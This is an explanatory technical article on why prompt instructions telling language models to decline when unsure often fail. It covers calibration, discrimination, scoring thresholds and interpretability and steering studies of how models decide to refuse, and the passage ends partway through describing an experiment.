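# Why telling a language model to refuse when unsure fails when the model misjudges what it knows

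## What a refusal instruction asks of a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers whether or not they have the facts. When they lack the facts, they often produce a plausible falsehood, called a hallucination. One easy way developers try to prevent this is to add a refusal instruction to the prompt, the text the model receives with the user's question. The instruction tells the model to decline when it doesn't know. A typical wording is "If you are not sure, say you don't know". In a system that looks up documents before answering, it might be "answer only if the documents contain the answer".

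An instruction to refuse when unsure calls for what is technically known as abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. The survey also covers refusals of harmful requests, but the instruction discussed here concerns only missing knowledge or evidence.

An instruction to refuse when unsure relies on the model to judge whether it is unsure. A model that has misjudged what it knows may well misjudge this too.

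### Three steps in one sentence

To follow "If you are not sure, say you don't know", a model has to do three things:

1. Form an answer, or at least a candidate for one.
2. Judge how likely that answer is to be right, or how well the supplied documents support it.
3. Compare that judgement with a standard for "sure enough", then answer or decline.

These steps describe the model's behaviour, not necessarily the order of its computation, and a model may well settle on declining before it has a candidate answer. Separating the steps is useful because each can fail on its own and because the instruction affects some much more than others.

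The judging step produces a self-assessment, which is the model's estimate of whether its answer is right or its evidence is sufficient. The model may state this estimate when asked (e.g. "80% confident"), which researchers call verbal confidence. Otherwise, researchers have to infer it from the probabilities the model gives to its next words or from its internal activity.

The wording of a refusal instruction most directly affects how confident the model must be to answer. "Not sure" sets a vague standard, "absolutely certain" a higher one, and "at least 90% confident" an exact one. None of these phrases gives the model information about the question. Suppose a user asks for the year of an obscure treaty, and the model's training data said a great deal about a more famous treaty between the same two countries. The model gives the famous treaty's year. This is a shared error, because the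 strong association that produces the wrong year also makes the model overconfident in it, so it doesn't refuse.

The available measurements suggest that a refusal instruction mostly leaves a model's estimate of whether it is right unchanged. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that the penalty for a wrong answer was anywhere from 0.1 to 100 points and asked how confident they were. The reported confidence hardly changed with the penalty. This result is only suggestive because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, verbal confidence may not match whatever estimate the model holds internally. An instruction could still change the estimate by prompting the model to work longer on the question and find something it would otherwise have missed, which would be new evidence of a sort. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*,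 also allows that a stated standard could itself shift the estimate.

### Where the standard should lie

How sure is sure enough depends on what a mistake costs. Give a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer a penalty of L points. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining scores 0. Answering is therefore at least as good whenever p(1 + L) ≥ L, that is, whenever

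p ≥ L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold. With L = 3 it is 3/4, or 75%. If a model gives four answers that each have a 75% chance of being right, on average three earn 3 points in total and one loses 3, for a net score of zero. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and the best policy is to answer everything.

The rule is much older than language models. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces it to work by Chow in 1957 on when a classifier should reject an input. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, restate it as a reward: if abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, guessing pays only above a 75% chance of being right. They point out that most benchmarks set the penalty at zero and so reward guessing, and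 they propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. A 2025 preprint of that argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), offers a sample line beginning "Answer only if you are > t confident". (It prints the penalty for 75% as 2; its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3.)

Ordinary refusal instructions don't state a confidence threshold. A developer who writes "if you are not sure" may have 60% in mind or 99%, so even a model that judges its own knowledge perfectly could refuse far more or far less often than the developer wants. Better wording fixes this. The harder problem is that a threshold rule assumes the model knows the probability that its answer is correct, when it has only its own estimate, which can be wrong in two different ways.

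### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model is calibrated at 80% confidence if 80% of a large batch of answers given at that level are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the usual measure of discrimination, the AUROC, as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, so 0.5 is equivalent to a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

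A model can be well calibrated without being able to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. A model that assigns 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one separates them perfectly but is badly overconfident about its mistakes. Anyone who knew this could set the threshold at 97% and withhold only the wrong answers. If the model were instead told to answer whenever its confidence was above 75%, it would withhold none of them.

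So calibration determines whether a stated threshold cuts where the developer meant it to. Discrimination determines how much any cut can achieve.

Two figures describe the result of a cut, and each misleads without the other. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers instead of declining. The error rate among answers is the share of the answers actually given that are wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, write them for N questions, of which the model answers C correctly and E wrongly:

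coverage = (C + E) / N, and error rate among answers = E / (C + E).

A model that declines every question makes no errors but helps no one, so a falling error rate may mean only that the model is declining more questions. Developers want targeted abstention, where the model declines mostly the questions it would have got wrong.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 questions, and the model would get 700 right and 300 wrong if it answered them all. Its self-assessment for each question is either "sure" or "unsure". It is "sure" for 600 of the questions the model would get right and 120 of those it would get wrong. The developer adds the instruction "If you are not sure, say you don't know", and the model always follows it.

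The model declines the other 280 questions. The instruction has worked in the sense that it removed 180 errors, though it also removed 100 right answers. The error rate among the 720 remaining answers falls from 30% to 16.7%. The 120 errors still among them are shared errors, which the model made while following the instruction.

A stricter instruction cannot remove the 120 wrong answers the model is sure of without also removing the 600 right ones, because the model cannot tell them apart. Calibration would not help either. A perfectly calibrated version of this model would assign a probability of 83.3% to each sure answer (600 out of 720) and 35.7% to each unsure one (100 out of 280). Under a 75% threshold, it would make the same 120 mistakes, and under a 90% threshold, it would decline every question.

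The developer might next ask the model to check its own answers. If the check draws on the same self-assessment, all 720 answers pass again, including the 120 errors. Suppose instead that the check is independent, such as a lookup in a reliable database. If it misses 30% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers, it lets through 36 of the 120 errors and 540 of the 600 right answers. The error rate among answers drops to 36 in 576, or 6.25%.

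| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Declined | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 700 | 300 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| Obey the instruction | 600 | 120 | 280 | 72% | 16.7% |
| Obey, then repeat the same self-assessment | 600 | 120 | 280 | 72% | 16.7% |
| Obey, then apply the independent check | 540 | 36 | 424 | 57.6% | 6.25% |

This result depends on the check being independent, meaning that its 30% miss rate also holds for errors that already looked right to the model. A check that catches 70% of errors in general but only 20% of the convincing ones would leave 96 of the 120 errors, and the error rate among answers would be 15.1%, barely better than with no check.

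Real self-assessments have more than two levels of confidence, so raising the standard for answering does remove some errors, but it also removes the right answers at the same level. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that reducing errors to 5% required discarding 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from about 0.95. In the published results they reviewed, the AUROC for realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The invented model above has an AUROC of 0.73, which is within that range.

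Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain why adjusting a model's confidence scores doesn't help much. They compare a model that may decline to answer with an ideal one that ranks its answers perfectly, accepting all the right ones before any wrong one. In the invented example, the ideal model would give 700 right answers and no errors. Standard calibration methods stretch or shrink the confidence scale but rarely change the order of the answers on it, so confident errors stay mixed in with right answers. Closing the gap between the model and the ideal requires a score that reorders the answers.

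Terven and colleagues ran something close to this comparison on Qwen3-14B, using 2,000 trivia questions and required confidence levels of 65% and 85%. Their baseline asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "True" as the score. With the raw score, the model answered 71.0% of the questions and got 35.7% of those answers wrong. After calibration, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. The AUROC stayed at 0.779, so the model declined more questions but was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Refitting the scale with 8,000 labelled examples made no further difference.

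A new checker was then trained on the same 8,000 labels to read each question and answer afresh. Errors fell to 14.5% of the answers given, and coverage rose to 30.9%. The fairest comparison is at the 65% level, where both methods answered about two questions in five. There, 23.0% of the baseline's answers were wrong, against 16.2% of those the new checker let through. The checker was an adapted copy of the same model, so it was much less independent than a database. Unlike the baseline, it had been trained on which answers turned out to be right, but this training transferred poorly to a second set of questions, where the checker still beat the baseline on average but scored worse than declining every question.

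### Three ways to fail

The worked example assumed that the model obeys the instruction perfectly, which isolates one failure, a wrong self-assessment. The model estimates whether it knows the answer, applies the standard correctly and still gives a false answer because its estimate was wrong.

A model can also judge well what it knows but not use that judgment when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides experimental evidence that confidence can drive abstention, but nothing guarantees that it always will. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic fields, and applied the threshold for answering themselves, using each model's stated confidence. When the penalty for an error was 10 points or more, all ten models scored better this way than when they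 decided for themselves, so their confidence contained information that their decisions had not used. All ten still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, so their confidence was useful but badly off.

The remaining possibility is that the model has learned to answer "I don't know" to prompts worded a certain way, without using its assessment of what it knows. Moon's results suggest this. In twelve versions of small open models, with the required confidence set at 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

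That flat response is not conclusive by itself, since models that rated nearly every answer below 50% would show it too. But without the added line, the higher requirement lowered abstention by 5.5 points, which could not happen if a model applied the rule to a stable estimate. Even with the added line, the few answers the models gave were right more than 80% of the time, whereas the same models were right on between 35% and 61% of questions when forced to answer everything. The models were still using some estimate to choose which questions to answer, even though the wording overrode the standard, so a refusal that uses no estimate is probably an extreme case.

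A single reply rarely reveals which failure has occurred. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model misjudged it or ignored a sound doubt, and frequent refusals look like caution whatever caused them. To tell the failures apart, researchers can apply the threshold to the model's confidence from outside the model and see whether the results improve, as Wang and colleagues did, or hold the required confidence fixed and change the phrasing, as Moon did. The repairs also differ. A mistaken self-assessment needs new evidence or a better check, while a few lines of code outside the model can use one that the model ignored. A refusal caused by phrasing may disappear when someone edits the prompt for an unrelated reason.

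## Claude 3.5 Haiku and names it only half recognises

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal process by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers a question or declines to. It found that signals for declining were on by default and that signals of familiarity switched them off. In one case the model recognised a name but did not know the fact the user wanted. The familiarity signals were still active, and the model made up an answer.

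### Features and attribution graphs

The neurons of a language model are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement that imitates them with 30 million features, which are units of internal activity that often stand for something a person can name, such as Texas or a famous athlete. For one prompt, an attribution graph shows which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced a particular word of its reply. The researchers prune the weak links and group related features by hand.

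The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers raise or lower the activations of a group of features in the original model and check whether the reply changes as the graph predicts. This intervention is a form of activation steering.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that it takes people hours to analyse even a prompt of a few dozen words, and that the graphs capture only a fraction of the computation.

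### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

The model learns to decline questions late in its training. Early training teaches it to continue text, and without the usual chat format it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". A sentence like that nearly always ends in a sport, so a guess is the natural continuation. Later training as an assistant discourages such guesses. When asked in the chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of such a sports figure.

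They drew one graph for the first word of that apology and another for the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Together the graphs suggest this sequence:

1. Features that are active in nearly every conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the reply towards an apology.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. These also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
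3. If the name is familiar, features specific to it activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group.
4. Features for sport meanwhile push the reply towards naming a sport. For Batkin, the push towards an apology is stronger. For Jordan, the inhibition has weakened that push, and the model answers "Basketball".

On this account, the model doesn't need to detect that Batkin is unknown. It declines because nothing has switched the refusal off.

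### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

The researchers then asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the features for declining. None of the "known answer" features was active for Batson.

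| Question about | Usual reply | Features the researchers forced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | "Known answer" and "known entity" up | Names a sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | "Known answer" down | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | "Unknown name" up | No refusal |
| A paper by Batson | Declines | "Known answer" up | Makes up an answer |
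| A paper by Karpathy | Wrong paper | "Known answer" and "known entity" far down | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit the graphs. But increasing the activity of the "unknown name" features should have made the model decline the question about Jordan, and it did not. The researchers also had to change feature activity well beyond its normal range to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

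Once the model was going to answer, the title was a reasonable guess, because Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is among the best known in that field. The familiar name probably both suggested the title and switched off the refusal, so the wrong citation and the failure to refuse would have the same cause.

Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model determines whether it knows an answer. They suggest the circuit for this judgement may differ from the one that computes the answer. The judgement could rest on something as coarse as the familiarity of the name, so the model could recognise a person without being able to recall the particular title the answer requires. This shortcut would work most of the time, because training data contains more about famous people than about obscure ones, but it would fail on an obscure fact about a famous person.

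*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a 2026 study, provides similar evidence from Bielik, a Polish language model, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. In these models, familiarity with a name did not reliably indicate factual accuracy. For Claude, the only evidence of a natural misfire comes from one citation prompt in a model that is now two years old. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models may judge their own knowledge in more sophisticated ways.

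### Entity recognition in Gemma and Llama

The idea that recognition controls refusal came from earlier research on open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) collected the names of almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and tested whether two of Google's models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, could complete facts about them, such as who directed a film. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest, including many of the half-known names that a model seems most likely to misjudge.

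They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into features, to look for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. The best ones were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. One feature responded to "12 Angry Men", a real film, and another to "20 Angry Men", an invented one.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which has only learned to continue text, but the directions they revealed also controlled refusal in the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction to Gemma 2 2B's internal activity made it decline almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. These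 results suggest that chat training reused an existing recognition signal. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that recognition affected recall. The unknown-entity direction reduced attention to the name in the later parts of the model that normally retrieve the facts. Catching the Karpathy error would have required the reverse influence, with a failed recall weakening the recognition.

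Steering shows what a feature can do when it is forced, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities and confirmed that it has a large effect. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined 79% of the questions instead of 33%. But the published method pushes the unknown-entity feature far above any value it takes on ordinary questions. When Che and Li set it to a high value within its natural range, the refusal rate on another 400 questions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

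Another test copied each feature's natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value into questions about known entities produced 12% of the normal difference in refusals, and copying the known-entity feature's value in the same way produced 5%. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero. A separate refusal direction, used to check the method, raised refusals by 29 points at natural values, so the weak results are not simply a failure of the test.

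The two features therefore track recognition and can force a refusal, but on their own they probably have little effect on whether the model ordinarily refuses. Recognition could still affect refusals through a broader pattern of activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li took the average difference in internal state between known and unknown entities. Copying values along that direction reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but removing them eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model compensated. The same doubt partly applies to the Claude experiments, since they also needed unusually strong interventions.

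Even perfect recognition doesn't guarantee a refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes an internal direction that separates invented entities from real ones without error, yet pushes the model towards making something up.

### A small model that answers by default

Not every model seems to refuse by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested three small open models on 784 factual questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data was meant to end. The paper most closely analysed Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All 147 refusals came on the questions about later events, nearly all of which named a year. On the other questions, the model gave 156 wrong answers.

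The model's internal state just before its first word contained information about whether it would decline or give a wrong answer. A simple classifier using that state beat the best prediction from the question alone by 7.4 percentage points. Kazei then searched 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder and found several that correlated with refusals. One was active on every refusal and made the model more likely to produce the word "As", the start of its usual "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Artificially increasing this feature's activation changed the first word to one that opens a refusal on all 30 wrongly answered questions in the test.

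But only about a third of those openings became real refusals. In the rest, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then answered. Inserting the opening words into the reply without changing the internal state produced about the same proportion of refusals, so the feature seems to control how a reply begins more than whether the model withholds the answer. Pushing the internal state the other way, along a related refusal direction, left correct answers almost unchanged and turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model had not been withholding answers it knew.

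Kazei found no matching feature for wrong answers. The features most closely associated with them were about topic and phrasing. The proposed explanation is that when the model gives a wrong answer, it is trying to answer as usual but lacks the fact.

That part fits the Claude account quite well. In Claude, "known answer" features were active for both the right answer about Jordan and the wrong one about Karpathy, and neither case required a signal meaning "this is false". The two accounts differ on the default. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and that a cue such as a recent date triggers refusal, which would mean it declines in response to wording. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it didn't answer correctly, and Kazei groups it with Claude. Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they had confidently answered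 wrongly, while the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. This could plausibly explain the difference, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The two studies also rely on different kinds of evidence. Lindsey and colleagues traced connections from features of the chat format to features for declining, while Kazei only inferred the default from which questions the model declined and from the missing marker. Still, the tendency to decline clearly varies between models. Gemma 2 2B declined only a third of the questions about unknown entities before Che and Li steered it. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that, when asked about people's names, some models often declined while others always produced a confident biography.

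The missing marker is limited evidence because Kazei's autoencoder came from the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and captured only half the variation in the model's internal states, so it could easily have missed a signal. Ferrando and colleagues had found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Kazei also found a strong signal of correctness spread across the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B. On one set of questions, it beat predictions from the question text by 25 points. Small models may differ in how much their internal states reflect their mistakes.

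### What a refusal instruction could change

None of the Claude prompts above contained a refusal instruction, so we can only infer how one would affect this circuit. It would most likely strengthen the features for declining, but that would not make a name any less familiar to the model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a parallel from research on harmful requests, where adding a safety instruction shifted a model's internal state in a direction that makes refusal more likely.

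As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the model's tendency to decline has a strength of 2, and it answers only when its recognition of a name is stronger than that. Suppose also that an instruction to refuse when unsure raises the tendency to 4.

| Question | Recognition | Fact available? | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous athlete, basic fact | 6 | Yes | Right answer | Right answer |
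| Famous athlete, obscure fact | 6 | No | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Half-recognised researcher A | 3 | No | Wrong answer | Declines |
| Half-recognised researcher B | 3 | Yes | Right answer | Declines |
| Invented name | 0 | No | Declines | Declines |

Like any stricter standard, the instruction removes a right answer (researcher B) along with an error (researcher A), and it leaves the error about the famous athlete in place. Karpathy's name activated the "known answer" features only weakly, so an instruction might well have stopped that mistake.

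*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It identifies the components that push towards answering and those that push towards declining in ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The answering components tended to act in earlier layers, and the declining ones often acted too late to reverse them. Amplifying the declining components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models wrongly answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they wrongly declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. This is roughly the trade-off in the invented example. Even extreme amplification did not eliminate the wrong answers.

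The models also held information that they didn't use when choosing whether to answer. A small classifier trained on the activity of the same components cut wrongful refusals to 12.7% and raised the accuracy of the choice between answering and declining by 12.2 points. But the experiment used questions that have no answer, or none in the supplied text, so it is weak evidence about errors like the Karpathy citation. It also changed the models' internal activity directly instead of instructing them to refuse.

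Tests that did change the prompt are consistent with a broad push towards declining, but they don't show what happened to recognition. *Dr. No* (2026) tried an abstention prompt on models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, the models handled unanswerable questions much better, but their accuracy on answerable ones collapsed. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding "Unknown" to the choices "True" and "False" could override an answer in the model's later layers, though the model often had enough evidence to give that answer. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, so much of the effect seems to come from adding a third option, whatever it says.

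Training a model to refuse also works poorly against false recognition. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on real associations with the subject, as the Karpathy citation did, from those with no such basis. After training on 1,000 examples of the first kind, paired with refusals, a model declined only 33% of new cases of that kind. After training on the second kind, it declined 28% of new cases of the first kind. The study attributes this to the internal states behind these errors, which vary too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a common pattern. One sentence in a prompt probably won't succeed where 1,000 training examples mostly failed. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) makes the same prediction for any failure that involves the model's self-assessment.

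A direct test would trace the Karpathy question with and without a refusal instruction. If the "can't answer" features became stronger while the "known answer" features stayed the same, that would support the inference. But if the instruction weakened the "known answer" features for Karpathy and not for Jordan, it would be correcting the false recognition.

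## Changing a model's confidence changes how often it refuses

Features for familiar and unfamiliar names can force a refusal, but they may matter little in ordinary use. There is better evidence that refusals depend on confidence, the model's estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a four-phase experiment. They measured models' confidence, let the models decline to answer, altered one model's confidence by activation steering, and finally told the models how confident they had to be to answer.

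### Confidence without the option to decline

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Kumaran and colleagues made them multiple choice by having a small language model write three wrong options for each. One resembled the right answer, one did not, and one was unrelated, such as "Golden Gate" for a question about who received an engineering award. They used 1,000 questions for the experiment and another 1,000 for calibration. They tested GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024), Google's Gemma 3 27B, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

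In the first phase, the researchers prompted each model to give only the number of the correct option. GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time. As its confidence, the researchers used the probability it assigned to the number it chose. These probabilities were much too high, so the researchers rescaled them to match the model's accuracy on the calibration questions. They also collected verbal confidence by showing each model its own answer and asking it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

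They measured confidence before giving the model the option to decline, because once a model can decline, the probability it gives to each answer partly reflects whether it is about to decline.

### A prompt that recommends caution

The second phase used the same questions but added a fifth option for declining to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option. It told the model to choose 5 if no answer was clearly correct, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. Every question did have a correct option. A model could therefore decline because it had low confidence in its answer or because of the warning, and the results can't fully separate these two causes.

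GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Kumaran and colleagues fitted an equation that predicted refusals from GPT-4o's first-phase confidence, how often it got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and the question's topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any other predictor, so GPT-4o probably wasn't reacting mainly to the questions' topic or wording.

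But confidence was a strong predictor only compared with the other predictors. On its own, it reduced the equation's prediction error by about 11%, and all the predictors together reduced it by 14%, so the equation left out much of what determined GPT-4o's refusals.

The equation also gives an implicit threshold, the confidence at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline. Kumaran and colleagues put it at about 77%, but this figure is rough, since the coefficients they print for confidence alone imply about 56%. Around the threshold, the chance of a refusal fell gradually, by about 12 percentage points for a 10-point rise in confidence. A 77% threshold would suit someone who thinks a wrong answer is about 3.3 times as bad as a right one is good, since 0.77/0.23 ≈ 3.3.

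The other three models also declined more often when they were less confident. Kumaran and colleagues tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions. The findings therefore describe only models that respond to a cautious prompt.

### What GPT-4o withheld

GPT-4o withheld more than half its answers, but the accuracy of the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The table compares its results per 1,000 questions with two calculated alternatives that have the same number of refusals.

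| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Accuracy among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 637 | 363 | 0 | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o's own choices | 300 | 134 | 566 | 69.1% |
| Decline at random | 276 | 158 | 566 | 63.7% |
| Answer the 434 most confident (estimate) | 356 | 78 | 566 | 82% |

When GPT-4o could decline, it gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones than when it answered every question. Declining as many questions at random would have removed about 361 right answers and 205 wrong ones, so GPT-4o avoided only about 24 more errors than chance. These are net figures, because GPT-4o's preferred choice among the four real options changed between the phases on 18% of the questions, and some of the answers it still gave had switched from right to wrong or the reverse.

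DeepSeek declined even more of the questions, 82%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 67.7% to 76.7%. By the same calculation, it withheld 539 right answers and 281 wrong ones, about 16 more wrong answers than if it had declined the same number of questions at random.

GPT-4o's confidence could have supported better choices about when to refuse. Its AUROC was 0.746 on the 1,000 questions in the experiment, which is the figure to compare with the refusals. The AUROC of 0.90 in the main text is for the calibration questions. The other models show a similar gap between the two sets of questions.

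Even 0.746 is high enough to improve on GPT-4o's result. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong ones. Under that assumption, answering only the 434 questions with the highest confidence would give an accuracy of about 82%, so GPT-4o achieved less than a third of the available improvement. It fell short mostly because it did not act on confidence that was sound. The 78 errors in that row are a different problem, because GPT-4o was confident in those answers.

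Verbal confidence offers a partial explanation. GPT-4o's verbal confidence had an AUROC of only 0.546, barely better than chance. Yet it predicted refusals almost as well as the measured probabilities did, and combining the two predicted them better than either alone. The same was broadly true of the other three models. Refusals therefore seem to depend on both the probabilities, which are moderately good at identifying right answers, and verbal confidence, which is nearly useless for this. Relying partly on verbal confidence would make a model withhold right and wrong answers almost alike.

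Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Gemma had better information than either confidence measure captured. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from Gemma's internal activity just before it answered, whether the answer would be right. The classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.59. Anything it detected beyond the two confidence measures did not predict refusals, so the researchers found no sign that Gemma's refusals drew on a hidden, more accurate judgement.

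Such weak targeting does more harm when errors carry a large penalty. If each error lost the 3.3 points that a 77% threshold implies, GPT-4o's 434 answers would score about -150 in total, and answering all 1,000 questions would score about -580. The cautious prompt therefore helped, but GPT-4o would have done better still by declining every question, which would score zero.

### Steering confidence in Gemma 3 27B

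The second phase showed that confidence and refusal go together, which could happen without one causing the other. The third phase tested for a cause by changing confidence directly. Steering requires access to a model's internal activity, so Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model:

1. They collected answers that Gemma got right with the cautious prompt. They picked 25 for which it was much more confident in its answer than in declining, and 25 for which the gap was small.
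2. They subtracted the average internal activity for the second group from that for the first. The result was a direction that should represent higher confidence.
3. They added this direction, or its opposite, to the model's activity while it answered 500 other questions with the same prompt.

Because all 50 answers were right, the direction should reflect differences in confidence rather than correctness. The additions were fairly small, between 1.5% and 6% of the usual size of that layer's activity.

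Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. It declined 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. This is the most direct evidence that errors in confidence lead to errors in refusal, because Gemma's refusal rate changed with its confidence even though the researchers gave it no new facts and kept the prompt the same.

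The refusals they produced were also poorly targeted. Gemma's answers were 53.7% accurate when it answered 93% of the questions and 59.2% accurate when it answered 33.5%. Per 1,000 questions, the second condition withheld about 301 more right answers and 294 more wrong ones than the first. Withholding the same number at random would have removed about 320 right answers and 275 wrong ones. A general loss of confidence made Gemma decline more questions, both those it would have got right and those it would have got wrong, as a prompt that only encourages caution might.

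Steering might have lowered Gemma's confidence, or changed Gemma's decision rule so that it declined more often at the same level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much each change contributed to the effect. They attributed 67.1% to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in the decision rule. The results were similar after they accounted for question difficulty.

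The ranking of the two routes is more informative than their exact shares. The analysis also found a direct effect, through neither route, equal to 39% of the total. The three shares add up to more than 100% because the equation is nonlinear, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge.

A more serious problem is that their measure of confidence includes the probability of refusing. They took the change in confidence in the best real option and subtracted the change in the probability of option 5, which is the refusal. Gemma chose whichever option had the highest probability, so a rise in the probability of option 5 is very close to a refusal by definition. The steering direction has the same weakness, because it came from answers that differed in how close Gemma was to declining. Some of what the researchers call confidence may be a readiness to answer.

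They made this choice because steering tends to work best when the direction comes from the same kind of prompt. Confidence in the real options also moved as predicted, so the result is not purely circular. A stricter test would take the direction from the first phase, when Gemma could not decline, and repeat the experiment in other models.

### A stated threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers included a confidence threshold in the prompt. They told the model to choose an answer and privately rate, from 0 to 100, the probability that an all-knowing judge would mark it correct. If the rating was above the threshold, the model should give its answer. If it was below, the model should output 5, which now meant asking a better-informed model for advice. The researchers tested thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

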